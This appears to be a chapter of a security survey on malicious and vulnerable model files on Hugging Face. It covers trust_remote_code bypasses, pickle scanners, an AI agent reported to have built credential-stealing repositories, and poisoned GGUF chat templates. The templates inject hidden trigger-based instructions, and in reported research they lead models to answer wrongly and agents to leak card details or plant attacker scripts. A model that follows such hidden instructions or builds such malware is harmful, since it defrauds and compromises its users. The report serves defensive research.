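Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during the six months, based on data from PyPI, the public store for Python packages. SiliconANGLE repeated the figure. Downloads are an imprecise measure of how many machines had these versions. Many companies reinstall a project's libraries for every automated test, so a single project can account for thousands of downloads. A company can also download a package once and copy it to a hundred servers, so downloads can understate the number of machines too.

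The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, or 0.7% of 232 million. If every one of those downloads was installed alongside a vulnerable copy of Transformers, and both packages had the same ratio of downloads to machines, fewer than one in a hundred vulnerable copies could have run the attack. Either assumption could be wrong, but 1.7 million is still a better starting point than 232 million for estimating exposure.

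Pluto Security argues that the need for the kernels package "concentrated rather than reduced the risk". It probably did both, since machines with GPUs often hold cloud passwords and private data, which makes them more valuable to an attacker, and far fewer machines had the package than the headline suggests. The company also writes that every GPU-accelerated setup for running models has kernels by default, which is hard to reconcile with its own count. Weekly downloads were growing quickly, though, from around 30,000 to around 270,000.

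The disagreement over which versions are vulnerable greatly affects the count of vulnerable downloads. In the same data, vulnerable releases made up roughly 35% of Transformers downloads in the period, so there were about 660 million downloads in total. Almost all the others must have been of older releases, since no fixed version existed until the end of the period. Taking the range in the CVE record literally would count those older releases as vulnerable too, nearly tripling the number of vulnerable downloads.

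These numbers don't measure how many people were attacked, because a victim also had to load a malicious model. Pluto Security reports no attack that used the flaw. On 26 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in MITRE's record, though this was before Pluto Security published its demonstration. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none happened, because victims would have seen no warning and had little reason to investigate.

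For comparison, the company cites Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a malicious repository that HiddenLayer had recently exposed. It drew about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, even though victims had to start its harmful program by hand. A malicious model could therefore plausibly reach many people, at least for a day. Nearly three months after the fix, people and automated systems were still downloading the vulnerable versions of Transformers seven or eight million times a week, about 23% of the total.

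### The evaluator as the victim

This attack reaches people who download unfamiliar models to test them. Suppose the company behind Alder has replaced its pickle file with a safetensors file, but someone has altered config.json to name a malicious kernel. An auditor inspects the weights, finds no Python files, leaves trust_remote_code off and loads the model. Loading it runs the attacker's code, which can access everything the auditor's account can read. The computer is therefore already compromised when the auditor prompts Alder to write malware, records the output and files a report about the model's behaviour.

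Alder's answers could look normal throughout. Pluto Security's write-up opens with a similar story, in which an engineer tests a model and sees nothing unusual, but the published demonstration did not show a model answering normally. Its kernel contained placeholder functions that let loading finish but would have stopped with an error if the network had called them. To produce normal answers, the malicious package would also have to do the attention calculation correctly, which the flaw did not prevent.

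A malicious kernel could also change the model's answers without changing any weights, because a kernel carries out part of the forward pass. The company does not discuss this possibility. To an auditor, this would look like a model-behaviour problem, but retraining would not fix it. The strange answers would disappear if the same weights were loaded on a clean machine with the standard attention code, which makes this a useful check when a model behaves differently in two places.

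Automated evaluation carries more risk than a single test on a laptop, because it loads one unfamiliar model after another without anyone watching. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no passwords and no outgoing network connection. Without a connection, the library could not have fetched the kernel, and the attacker's code could not have sent anything out. The company also suggests rejecting any configuration file that contains unexpected fields whose names start with an underscore. This check is easy to add, but it would not have caught the flaw described next.

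### A configuration file that granted its own permission

The LightGlue flaw, CVE-2026-5241, is the one most similar to the kernel flaw. A LightGlue model's configuration can refer to a second configuration, which the library also loads. When loading the second one, Transformers 5.2.0 used the trust_remote_code value from the model's own config.json instead of the user's. An attacker could set the value to True in that file, and the library would run the attacker's Python code even if the user had explicitly chosen False. NVD's entry lists "model evaluation workers" among the systems at high risk.

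Both flaws arose because a field in a downloaded file could overwrite a value that only the user or the library should control. The LightGlue flaw is arguably the worse mistake, because the file could change the security setting itself. However, it affected only one family of models, whereas an attacker could overwrite the private attention value in a model of any architecture.

### Diffusers and the check in the wrong place

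Hugging Face's Diffusers library loads models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026) disclosed a group of flaws in the library on 27 July in *FaceHugger*. Both work at Zafran Labs, a security company's research arm. They found several ways around Diffusers' own trust_remote_code setting.

The library loaded a model in two stages. It first fetched the configuration and checked whether the model needed custom code, then fetched the remaining files and imported any custom code it found. It did not repeat the check in the second stage, so an attacker only needed to supply code that the first stage would miss and the second would find.

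Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a programming error, CVE-2026-44827, that let custom code bypass a check. If the user had not asked for custom code, the loader built a file name from None, Python's value for "nothing", and looked for that file in the repository. The check used different logic and did not cover that file, so a publisher who supplied one could have it run.

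CVE-2026-45804 was exploitable because the library contacted the Hub once for the check and again for the load, about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. A publisher who changed the repository in between could present a harmless configuration to the check and a different one to the loader. The attack worked only on a first download, when the user's machine had no saved copy. Targeting a particular user would be difficult, but the publisher of a popular model could make the change briefly, undo it, and expect to compromise someone. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package*, the user received a fully functional pipeline, meaning a model ready for use. This supports the point about normal behaviour more firmly than Pluto Security's imagined engineer does.

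The third identifier, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants. In one, a user loaded a model from one repository and asked for custom code from another. According to the official description, reproduced by the security company Rapid7, the library checked the first repository's list of files and then ran the second repository's code. Another variant bypassed the check when the model was already in a folder on the user's computer.

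GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) attributes the variants to where the developers put the check: inside the download function instead of at the point where the library loads the code. Any route that avoided the download function also avoided the check. The Hacker News instead traces all the variants to a "time-of-check to time-of-use" fault, in which a program checks something and then uses it after it may have changed. This is a weaker general explanation. It fits the 0.3-second race, but it fits the others less well, because nothing has to change between the check and the load when the check is run on the wrong repository or not run at all.

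The Diffusers flaws all have the same root cause as the kernel flaw. Transformers checked architecture code but had no check where it imported a kernel. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in similar ways. Transformers 5.3.0 added a check to the kernel loader, and Diffusers 0.38.0, released later, on 1 May 2026, moved its check to the loading step.

Official warnings were slow here too. Infosecurity Magazine dates the CVEs to May, but the timing flaw's record in GCVE (2026), another vulnerability catalogue, has a publication date of 15 July, more than ten weeks after the repair. Zafran has also reported a parallel flaw in Transformers to Hugging Face, whose security team has acknowledged it.

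### Local copies of a model

The variant that worked from a local folder is awkward for auditors, since a careful one may well download a model, inspect the files, and then load the saved copy. Transformers had a similar weakness in how it handled Python code that a publisher can ship to change how a model picks its words. The library required the user's permission to run such code from the Hub, but ran it without permission from a local folder. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows the change Hugging Face made to close this gap. The developers had presumably assumed that people know what is on their own disks, but people often don't know what is in a folder they have just downloaded from the Hub.

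The Diffusers maintainers advise anyone who cannot upgrade to search a local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it. This would not have helped against the kernel flaw, because the code was in someone else's repository.

### A file saved without permission

The premature file copy described in CERT/CC's September 2026 note (CVE-2026-80047) involves the same kind of code for picking words, but it is much less serious because the library still did not run the code without consent. CERT/CC has since added a statement from Hugging Face to the note.

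Hugging Face confirms the fault and traces it to a change in version 4.57.0. Versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 asked for permission before fetching the file, but 4.57.0 fetched it first. As with the kernel flaw, developers introduced the problem while revising code that had been safe. Until 4.57.6, an ordinary model load was enough to save the file. From 5.0.0, the user also had to request custom code for generating text. The company released a fix on 9 September.

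However, Hugging Face rejects CISA's severity score of 7.8 and rates the flaw 4.3. CISA's score is the same as that of CVE-2026-4372, and OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) still lists it. Hugging Face points out that CISA assumed complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. That would make sense if the attacker's code ran, but according to the advisory itself, it did not. Hugging Face is surely right on this point, because two flaws with the same score should not differ so greatly in what an attacker can do.

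The one remaining disagreement is whether a saved file could run later, when the user loads another model that they trust. CERT/CC warns that it might. Hugging Face replies that each saved file's location includes a 40-character code for the exact revision of its repository, so files from two repositories cannot be confused. It has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Without a demonstration, it is sensible to classify the flaw as a real but minor security vulnerability, because the library broke its own rule about consent and left an unwanted file behind.

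### PyTorch's restricted loader

An earlier flaw in PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434, let an attacker run code even when the user had turned on weights_only, the setting for the restricted pickle loader. It was disclosed in April 2025, and NVD rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Pluto Security considers it the same class of bug as the kernel flaw, because in both cases a documented safe mode did not cover every path to running code.

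The two attacks are only loosely comparable. The PyTorch attack came in a weight file and did not involve trust_remote_code, while the Transformers attack came in a configuration file, so fixing one would not have fixed the other. But in both cases, users had followed the official advice and could not have known that it was insufficient. For this reason, Pluto Security recommends treating loading any model as running code, whatever the settings.

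Even when the weights_only setting works, it gives no protection if a programmer leaves it out. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes this mistake in the part of Transformers that resumes interrupted training, which opened one of the saved files without turning the setting on. Trail of Bits had found the same mistake in the safetensors conversion script three years earlier. The Transformers flaw was dangerous mainly on computers with PyTorch older than 2.6, which did not yet use the restricted loader by default.

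## Scanning public model collections for unsafe files

Researchers found the flaws in Transformers and Diffusers by reading the libraries' source code. More than two million repositories are too many to read this way, so hosting platforms and security companies use scanners, programs that inspect model files in bulk and flag suspicious ones. The results are often reported as a single count of "unsafe" or "vulnerable" models, which is hard to interpret because it usually mixes vulnerable programs, malicious files and unsafe practices.

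A vulnerable program contains a mistake that an attacker can exploit. The Transformers library was one until Hugging Face fixed it, and the Python code in a model repository can be one too, even if its publisher meant no harm. A malicious file, such as a pickle with a hidden command, is built to do harm, and the platform should remove it. An unsafe practice makes an attack easier to carry out or harder to notice, but does no damage by itself. The most common example is publishing ordinary weights as a pickle, which the publisher would do well to convert to a safer format.

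### Reading a pickle without running it

A pickle scanner collects the names of the functions a file would import, without running the file, and compares them with a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a blocklist of functions considered dangerous. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags any function not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

Other tools do run the file. ModelTracer loads it and records the resulting operating system calls, such as a call to start another program. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that this method found 14 malicious models among 12,793, but that it takes more computing power and needs an isolated machine. ModelTracer records only what happens in that run, so it could miss a command set to run only on a particular date or computer.

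Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-sharing platforms in October 2025 and found documented automated scanning only at Hugging Face, which checks each upload for malware, suspicious pickles and leaked passwords. OpenMMLab, a small collection of image-recognition models, relies on human reviewers. OpenCSG, which has about 190,000 repositories, had no documented scanner at the time, but Pradhan and colleagues now list one. None of the five platforms isolated a model's custom code while it ran.

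### Harmless files that scanners flag

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, surveyed 10,023 popular Hub repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. This suggests that most publishers of new repositories choose other formats. It does not show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year, because the 44.9% figure from Kellas and colleagues covered popular repositories of every age. The old files still matter, because repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month in that earlier study.

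Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the newer survey. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used a Python function called getattr to rebuild part of the network. This function fetches a named part of an object, which is routine in Python but can also help an attacker. The label is defensible if "unsafe" means that a file uses a risky function, but users are more likely to read it as a malware warning, which would be wrong for all 21 files.

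The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files that had no Hugging Face result, and again found nothing malicious. They then ran the three scanners on all 706 harmless files and on nine files that researchers had built as attacks.

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged, of those it scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
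| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling flagged 99.6% of harmless files because its default list permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, while almost every real model also needs functions from a machine-learning library. It therefore gives an auditor almost no information. ModelScan looks much better, but it could not process about three files in ten. All its false alarms came from the 21 YOLO-type files that Hugging Face had also flagged.

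### Why lists miss attacks

A blocklist contains only the functions its developers thought of. Pradhan and colleagues cite more than a hundred packages on PyPI that can run code, and anyone can publish another. An allowlist avoids this problem, but it approves functions by name, and an approved name is safe only if it refers to the code the scanner's developers expect. An instruction's effect can also depend on earlier instructions in the file, which a scanner will miss if it checks each name separately.

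A scanner can fail even earlier, when it tries to find the pickle. Model files are often archives with the pickle inside, and frameworks locate it in different ways. Seven of the nine attack files exploited these differences, and none of the three scanners could process any of the seven. Trail of Bits had found a related weakness in safetensors, where two programs could read different models from one file. ModelScan read the other two attack files, which Qin and colleagues had built themselves, but passed both as harmless. PickleScan flagged them only because they contained an unfamiliar import, without working out what the files would do.

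Pradhan and colleagues built three new kinds of malicious pickle and tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs. The most successful kind evaded the scanners 63% of the time. The researchers report that it also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, and they believe it is the first attack to do so. If they are right, users who leave weights_only on have less protection than PyTorch's documentation implies.

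Developers usually respond to such research by adding the new function or trick to a list. Pradhan and colleagues call this a "soft" patch because it addresses one attack but leaves pickle able to call functions. They propose broader changes to the restricted loader and to Fickling, which raised the loader's F1 score by 19% and Fickling's by 5%. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The gains are useful but modest, and Fickling's score had a lot of room to improve.

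### PickleBall and program analysis

A single list has to suit every model, but audio and image models need different functions. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate list for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which kinds of object its models can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model from that library, PickleBall permits those functions and blocks the rest. It is strictly a restricted loader rather than a scanner, but an auditor can use its list to check whether a normal model of that type would need a suspicious import.

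The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 that they classed as malicious. It blocked all 84, loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models. Qin and colleagues later examined the malicious set and found that one of its files, an unusual sentiment classifier, was harmless.

PickleBall still failed on 51 harmless models, 36 of them from the YOLO family. A user who needs one of those models will be tempted to switch the protection off, as some library developers have done with PyTorch's loader. An attacker could also try to do harm using only the functions PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have made attacks harder.

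### DITTO and context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, checks both a function's name and what the file does with the function. It lets the real framework, such as PyTorch, find the pickle inside the model file, then takes over before any instruction runs. This prevents the scanner and the loader from reading different parts of the file. DITTO then works through the instructions, carrying out the harmless ones and replacing each risky import or call with a placeholder that records what the file would have done and with which values.

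DITTO next discards the steps unconnected to a risky one. For one malicious model on the Hub, this reduced a record of 258 steps to two, in which the file imported a function that runs text as a program and then passed it text written by the attacker. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then checks whether the remaining steps are a normal part of rebuilding a model. For a YOLO file, those steps would show getattr fetching part of a neural network, and the language model should classify the file as harmless.

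Qin and colleagues tested DITTO three times on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It detected every malicious file and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.966. The best existing scanner scored 0.776.

The comparison somewhat favours DITTO because the test set includes the YOLO files and attacks that the researchers had already seen other scanners get wrong. They also do not list ShadowPickle among the sources of their malicious files, so DITTO's perfect detection rate may not extend to it. This gap is serious because DITTO takes its list of routine functions from the restricted loader that Pradhan and colleagues say they bypassed. A language model also makes the final decision after reading material from the attacker's file, so an attacker could try to write something that misleads it.

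Even DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% becomes a burden on a large collection, because malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues report that an earlier scanner, MalHug, found 91 in about 760,000. If all of those had been pickle files and DITTO had scanned them, it would have flagged about 5,300 harmless models, or 58 for every malicious one. PickleScan, with a rate of 25.4%, would have flagged more than 2,000 harmless models for every malicious one. These are rough estimates, since MalHug may have missed some attacks, but with so many false alarms, someone still has to examine a flagged file before calling it malware. DITTO's short explanation of each alarm would make that job much easier than PickleScan's one-line warning.

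### Scanning the code that comes with models

Pickle scanners mostly ignore the Python code in a repository. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on their collection, including PickleScan, ModelScan and the virus scanner ClamAV, and none flagged any code that runs during loading. The lack of alerts is weak evidence that the code was safe, because the tools were largely built to inspect other things.

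The researchers therefore relied on programs that analyse source code. Their repositories came from Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. On Hugging Face, 36,697 repositories, or 1.74% of the total, had such code. The repositories from all five sources contained 128,487 Python files, 67,009 of which could run during loading.

Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories and produced about 95,000 alerts. About 78% of the alerts were for assert statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. Python can skip these statements in optimised mode, so they make poor security checks, but using one to confirm the shape of an array is not dangerous. Another 4% were for downloads from the Hub without a fixed revision, an unsafe practice that Hugging Face warns against.

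CodeQL, which follows data through a program, flagged 5.2% of the repositories. Over 98% of its alerts were for comparing a secret in a way that might reveal it through small differences in timing. Model code is very unlikely to contain that many secrets. A likely explanation is the word "token", which means a kind of password in security software and a piece of text in a language model. A tool that relies on variable names can easily confuse the two, and this confusion may also account for many of Bandit's 10,000 or so alerts about passwords written into the code.

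YARA, a malware tool that compares files with known signatures, matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but most matches were for a 3D drawing file format. Semgrep, another pattern-matching tool, flagged fewer repositories, but its alerts were more relevant to security. It produced 494 alerts for eval, a Python function that runs text as code. If an outsider can control that text, the code is vulnerable, so these alerts would be a good place for a human reviewer to start.

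Siddiq and colleagues conclude that serious injection and deserialisation vulnerabilities (flaws that let outside data run as code) are widespread. Their counts show only that code patterns associated with these flaws are widespread, and the researchers concede that the timing alerts may not always be exploitable. Nobody has yet shown how many of the 45,000 repositories an attacker could exploit, and the number can't be worked out from the alert totals.

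Their study of developers' discussions covered 612 issues, proposed changes and forum posts about trust_remote_code and PyTorch Hub's similar setting, trust_repo. Many developers thought turning the setting on only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision. Some wanted to avoid the setting altogether, and some model competitions prohibit it. These misunderstandings can affect whether a malicious file runs, but scanning the repositories cannot detect them.

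### How flagged models spread

A model on the Hub can harm only people who use it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for uses of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The names appeared in over 21,000 places across more than 5,000 repositories. The researchers also traced the flagged models to 185 software packages, over 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face, and 419 models that other people had made by training them further.

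Protect AI flagged one sentiment classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The classifier had 594 references in 449 repositories. Developers trained 24 further models from it and used it in 82 applications on Hugging Face.

Nguyen and colleagues call all the flagged models "vulnerable", which misleadingly groups different problems together. A flag may mean that a model contains a hidden command, or only that it uses a function the scanner classes as unsafe. The database also covers backdoors in a model's architecture and unsafe operations that occur while the model runs. ModelScan, the open-source version of the database's scanner, flagged all 21 of the harmless files that Qin and colleagues checked. Some of the 16,977 models are surely malicious, but we can't tell how many from the total. The 594 references could mean that hundreds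 of projects have a dangerous dependency, or that they use a popular classifier in an old format.

The study's evidence on how developers load these models is more useful, because it does not depend on whether a particular flag is correct. The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. None of the recurring patterns they found included code that checked where a model came from or whether somebody had altered it. Developers mostly relied on the framework's defaults, and some switched protections off. This method would not detect any checks a company made before a model reached the program. But for many projects, the default settings in PyTorch and Transformers are probably the only protection, so a flaw in those defaults can affect people who have never heard of the setting involved.

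### Malicious files that exploit no flaw

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a group of repositories on the Hub built to steal passwords. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. A new account had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository held Python code that collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it and saved them to the attacker's repository on the Hub. The code ran if the user set trust_remote_code to True.

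The attack has no CVE and exploited no mistake in Transformers, which behaved as documented. The same repository contained two malicious pickle files and a malicious chat template, but PyTorch's default settings block the pickles and Transformers' normal template handling blocks the template attack. Someone with fully updated software who trusted the publisher could still have had every password on the machine stolen. Updating a library cannot prevent this, because the user has given permission for the code to run.

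JFrog is confident that ARTEX, an AI agent that carries out attacks using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built and uploaded the files. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first model, the agent tested it on its own machine and so published its own access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had loaded them.

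Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the malicious repository that Pluto Security cited for comparison, relied even less on the software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it imitated a real OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and told users to run a program that would supposedly set up the model. On Windows, the program installed software that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated the repository's 244,000 downloads to make it look trustworthy, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of victims.

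In both cases the right response was to remove the repositories and warn anyone who had used them. The developers of Transformers would have had nothing to fix if an auditor had reported either case to them as a vulnerability.

### The limits of a clean scan

A file may have no warning because it was never scanned. One of the 685 pickle files without a Hugging Face result was from IBM and had 2.6 million downloads a month. An auditor should therefore check whether a scan finished and which files it covered.

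A scan result applies only to the version of the files scanned and the version of the scanner used. Developers have updated their scanners after researchers disclosed new attacks, so a file that passed last year might fail today. A scan also covers only what is in the repository, so it would have missed the malicious kernel in the Transformers attack. A clean result is still useful because it rules out many of the crude attacks that people actually upload.

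A file scan gives no information about how the model behaves. Protect AI's database does, however, include a category for backdoors that add extra steps to a model's calculation. A scanner can look for these because they alter the model's structure, but a backdoor that comes from training changes only the weights.

Scanners may also miss a file that affects both security and behaviour. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a search of 3.27 million repositories that found five models with malicious instructions in their chat templates.

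## Chat templates: where code flaws and changed behaviour meet

A chat template is a program, so it can run commands on the user's computer if the loader doesn't restrict it. Even a restricted template can change the model's answers by adding instructions to a conversation without the user seeing them.

### The GGUF format

Most of the research on malicious templates concerns GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. Popular programs that read it include llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. A safetensors release usually spreads its settings over several JSON files, but GGUF keeps everything in one file, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains. The file starts with a header, followed by a block of metadata that holds the architecture settings, the tokenizer and the chat template, and then the tensors.

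Model developers usually publish their weights at full precision. Volunteers then convert them to GGUF and quantise them, which means storing each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Users often get the file from someone who had no part in training the model and who can edit the template without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hub held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. These files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read.

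### From a conversation to a prompt

Suppose a user types "Hi there!" and the model answers "Hi there, how can I help you today?" The chat program stores two records, each with a role (user or assistant) and a text. A typical template goes through the records in order and writes each one as a start-of-turn marker, the role, the text, and an end-of-turn marker. When the user wants another reply, the template ends by opening a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

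NobodyWho shows the text, hidden from the user, that two models receive for this exchange. For Gemma 4, a Google model, it starts with the opening marker and the word "user", followed on the next line by the greeting and the closing marker. The reply follows in the same format, with the word "model" in place of "user". LFM2, another small model, uses an extra marker at the very beginning, different turn markers, and the word "assistant" instead of "model".

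The network learned from text in one format, so a template that produces a different format can make its answers worse. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a mismatched format led models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. An unintentional mistake in a template could therefore be enough to make Alder write malware when asked.

Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language also used to generate web pages. It has loops and conditions, which templates need for features such as tool use and system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation). The loader runs the template again for every reply.

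### CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python

The llama-cpp-python package lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to the GitLab Advisory Database, it read the chat template from a GGUF file's metadata when loading the model and ran the template whenever it built a prompt. For both steps it used Jinja's ordinary settings, which are meant for templates that a program's own developers write.

Under those settings, a template can start from the Python objects that the program gives it and follow links between objects until it reaches functions that run system commands. Web developers call this attack server-side template injection. An attacker needed only to put such a template in a GGUF file with genuine weights. The command would run when the victim's program first used the template to build a prompt.

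Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to the internals of Python objects. Ordinary loops and conditions still work, so the change should not affect legitimate templates. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions from 0.2.30 up to but not including 0.2.72 as vulnerable, and OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6.

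The flaw now threatens only people with an old copy of the package, though attackers may still be looking for them. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) shows an exploit-prediction score of 61.8%, the estimated chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Canary, a self-published scan of more than 130,000 templates, reports 20 that would run code in a vulnerable loader. Some of these may be researchers' demonstrations, and no one has independently confirmed Canary's claim of zero false positives.

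This case is easy to classify as a code flaw. The package gave untrusted templates capabilities that no chat template needs, and one change to the package blocked every template that relied on them. Finding the flaw and confirming the fix did not require querying the model.

### A poisoned template that runs no command

In 2025 the AI security company Pillar Security described an attack that the sandbox does not stop. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* calls it "Poisoned GGUF Templates". The template writes text, as it is supposed to, but some of that text is an instruction from the attacker.

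Fogel and colleagues, who include researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, define the attack precisely. Let m be a conversation, T the original template and T′ the poisoned one. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π. Then

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ;

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The instruction goes at the top, in the system prompt, which models are trained to give the most authority. If the trigger is absent, the two templates produce identical text, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

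The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on factual questions. The poisoned template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when the prompt included the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". They ran each model with the clean and the poisoned template, with and without the trigger, on 500 questions per combination. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no trigger, and barely changed when only the trigger or only the poisoned template was present. With both, it fell to 15%. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood with the clean template but said medicine with the poisoned one.

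In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. No model produced the address without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in four programs for running models, including llama.cpp and Ollama.

The harm can be greater if the model controls an agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues gave a poisoned model to an agent that shops in a web browser. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on any payment page. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In all five trials with a different trigger, "make it production ready", a coding agent inserted a link to an attacker's script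 into the website it was building. There were few trials, but the agents did neither of these things in the eight trials without the trigger.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, also requiring no training, on models that sort texts into categories. The attack therefore does not seem limited to the tasks one team chose.

### The Malspark scan

Criminals were soon using templates as well. On 27 November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub for the Malspark project. The five malicious models that ThreatRoundup described were all GGUF files and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

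Two of the files came from an account called Mir2k. After the last tensor, both contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. Programs that load GGUF files ignore data there, but the safetensors loader has rejected it since the Trail of Bits review. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model would begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

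Reports disagree about whether the trojan could start by itself. Düzgün's summary says that the template makes the model print the command, and a printed command does nothing until someone runs it. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) also says that chatting with the model does not infect the computer. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which summarises a Japanese news story, says that the malware would run once an application had read the new template, but this is almost certainly a misunderstanding. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to start the trojan. The user had to copy the command and run it, although an agent with permission to run commands might have done so without asking.

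The trojan could steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files when Düzgün tested them. One copy of the trojan was compressed, which removed the byte patterns these tools look for.

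The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had no hidden program. When the common phrase "What is" appeared, their templates inserted a false system instruction telling the model to download a script and run it. The attack targeted coding agents that can use the command line. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

The download count does not justify the word "victims" in Düzgün's title. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 of the downloads, and ThreatRoundup notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that would prompt users to start it. Nobody has reported how many people ran the command. According to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, total downloads had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models.

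KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five Hub repositories disabled on 29 November, but one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick compared checksums and confirmed that the model file was identical. Ollama packages can also carry a separate template, as NobodyWho points out, so a matching file does not by itself prove that the trap would work there, but Faisal reports that the trap was intact.

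Five malicious models is a very low number, about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories that Faisal says the scan covered, and the count is probably incomplete. Fogel and colleagues describe several ways to hide a trigger from a scanner, such as encoding it so that the template decodes it. Canary reports four templates that change a model's answers without running code, but doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Düzgün's scan should have found them.

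### Security finding or behaviour problem

The CVE-2024-34359 attack and the PowerShell attack both end with a command running on the victim's computer. The template that makes a model give wrong answers is harder to classify because no command runs.

A tampered chat template can reasonably be treated as a security matter, because someone has compromised the file's integrity and the person who downloads it does not get the model they expected. Restoring the original template takes minutes, and the same weights then give correct answers. The organisation that trained the model may never have seen the altered file.

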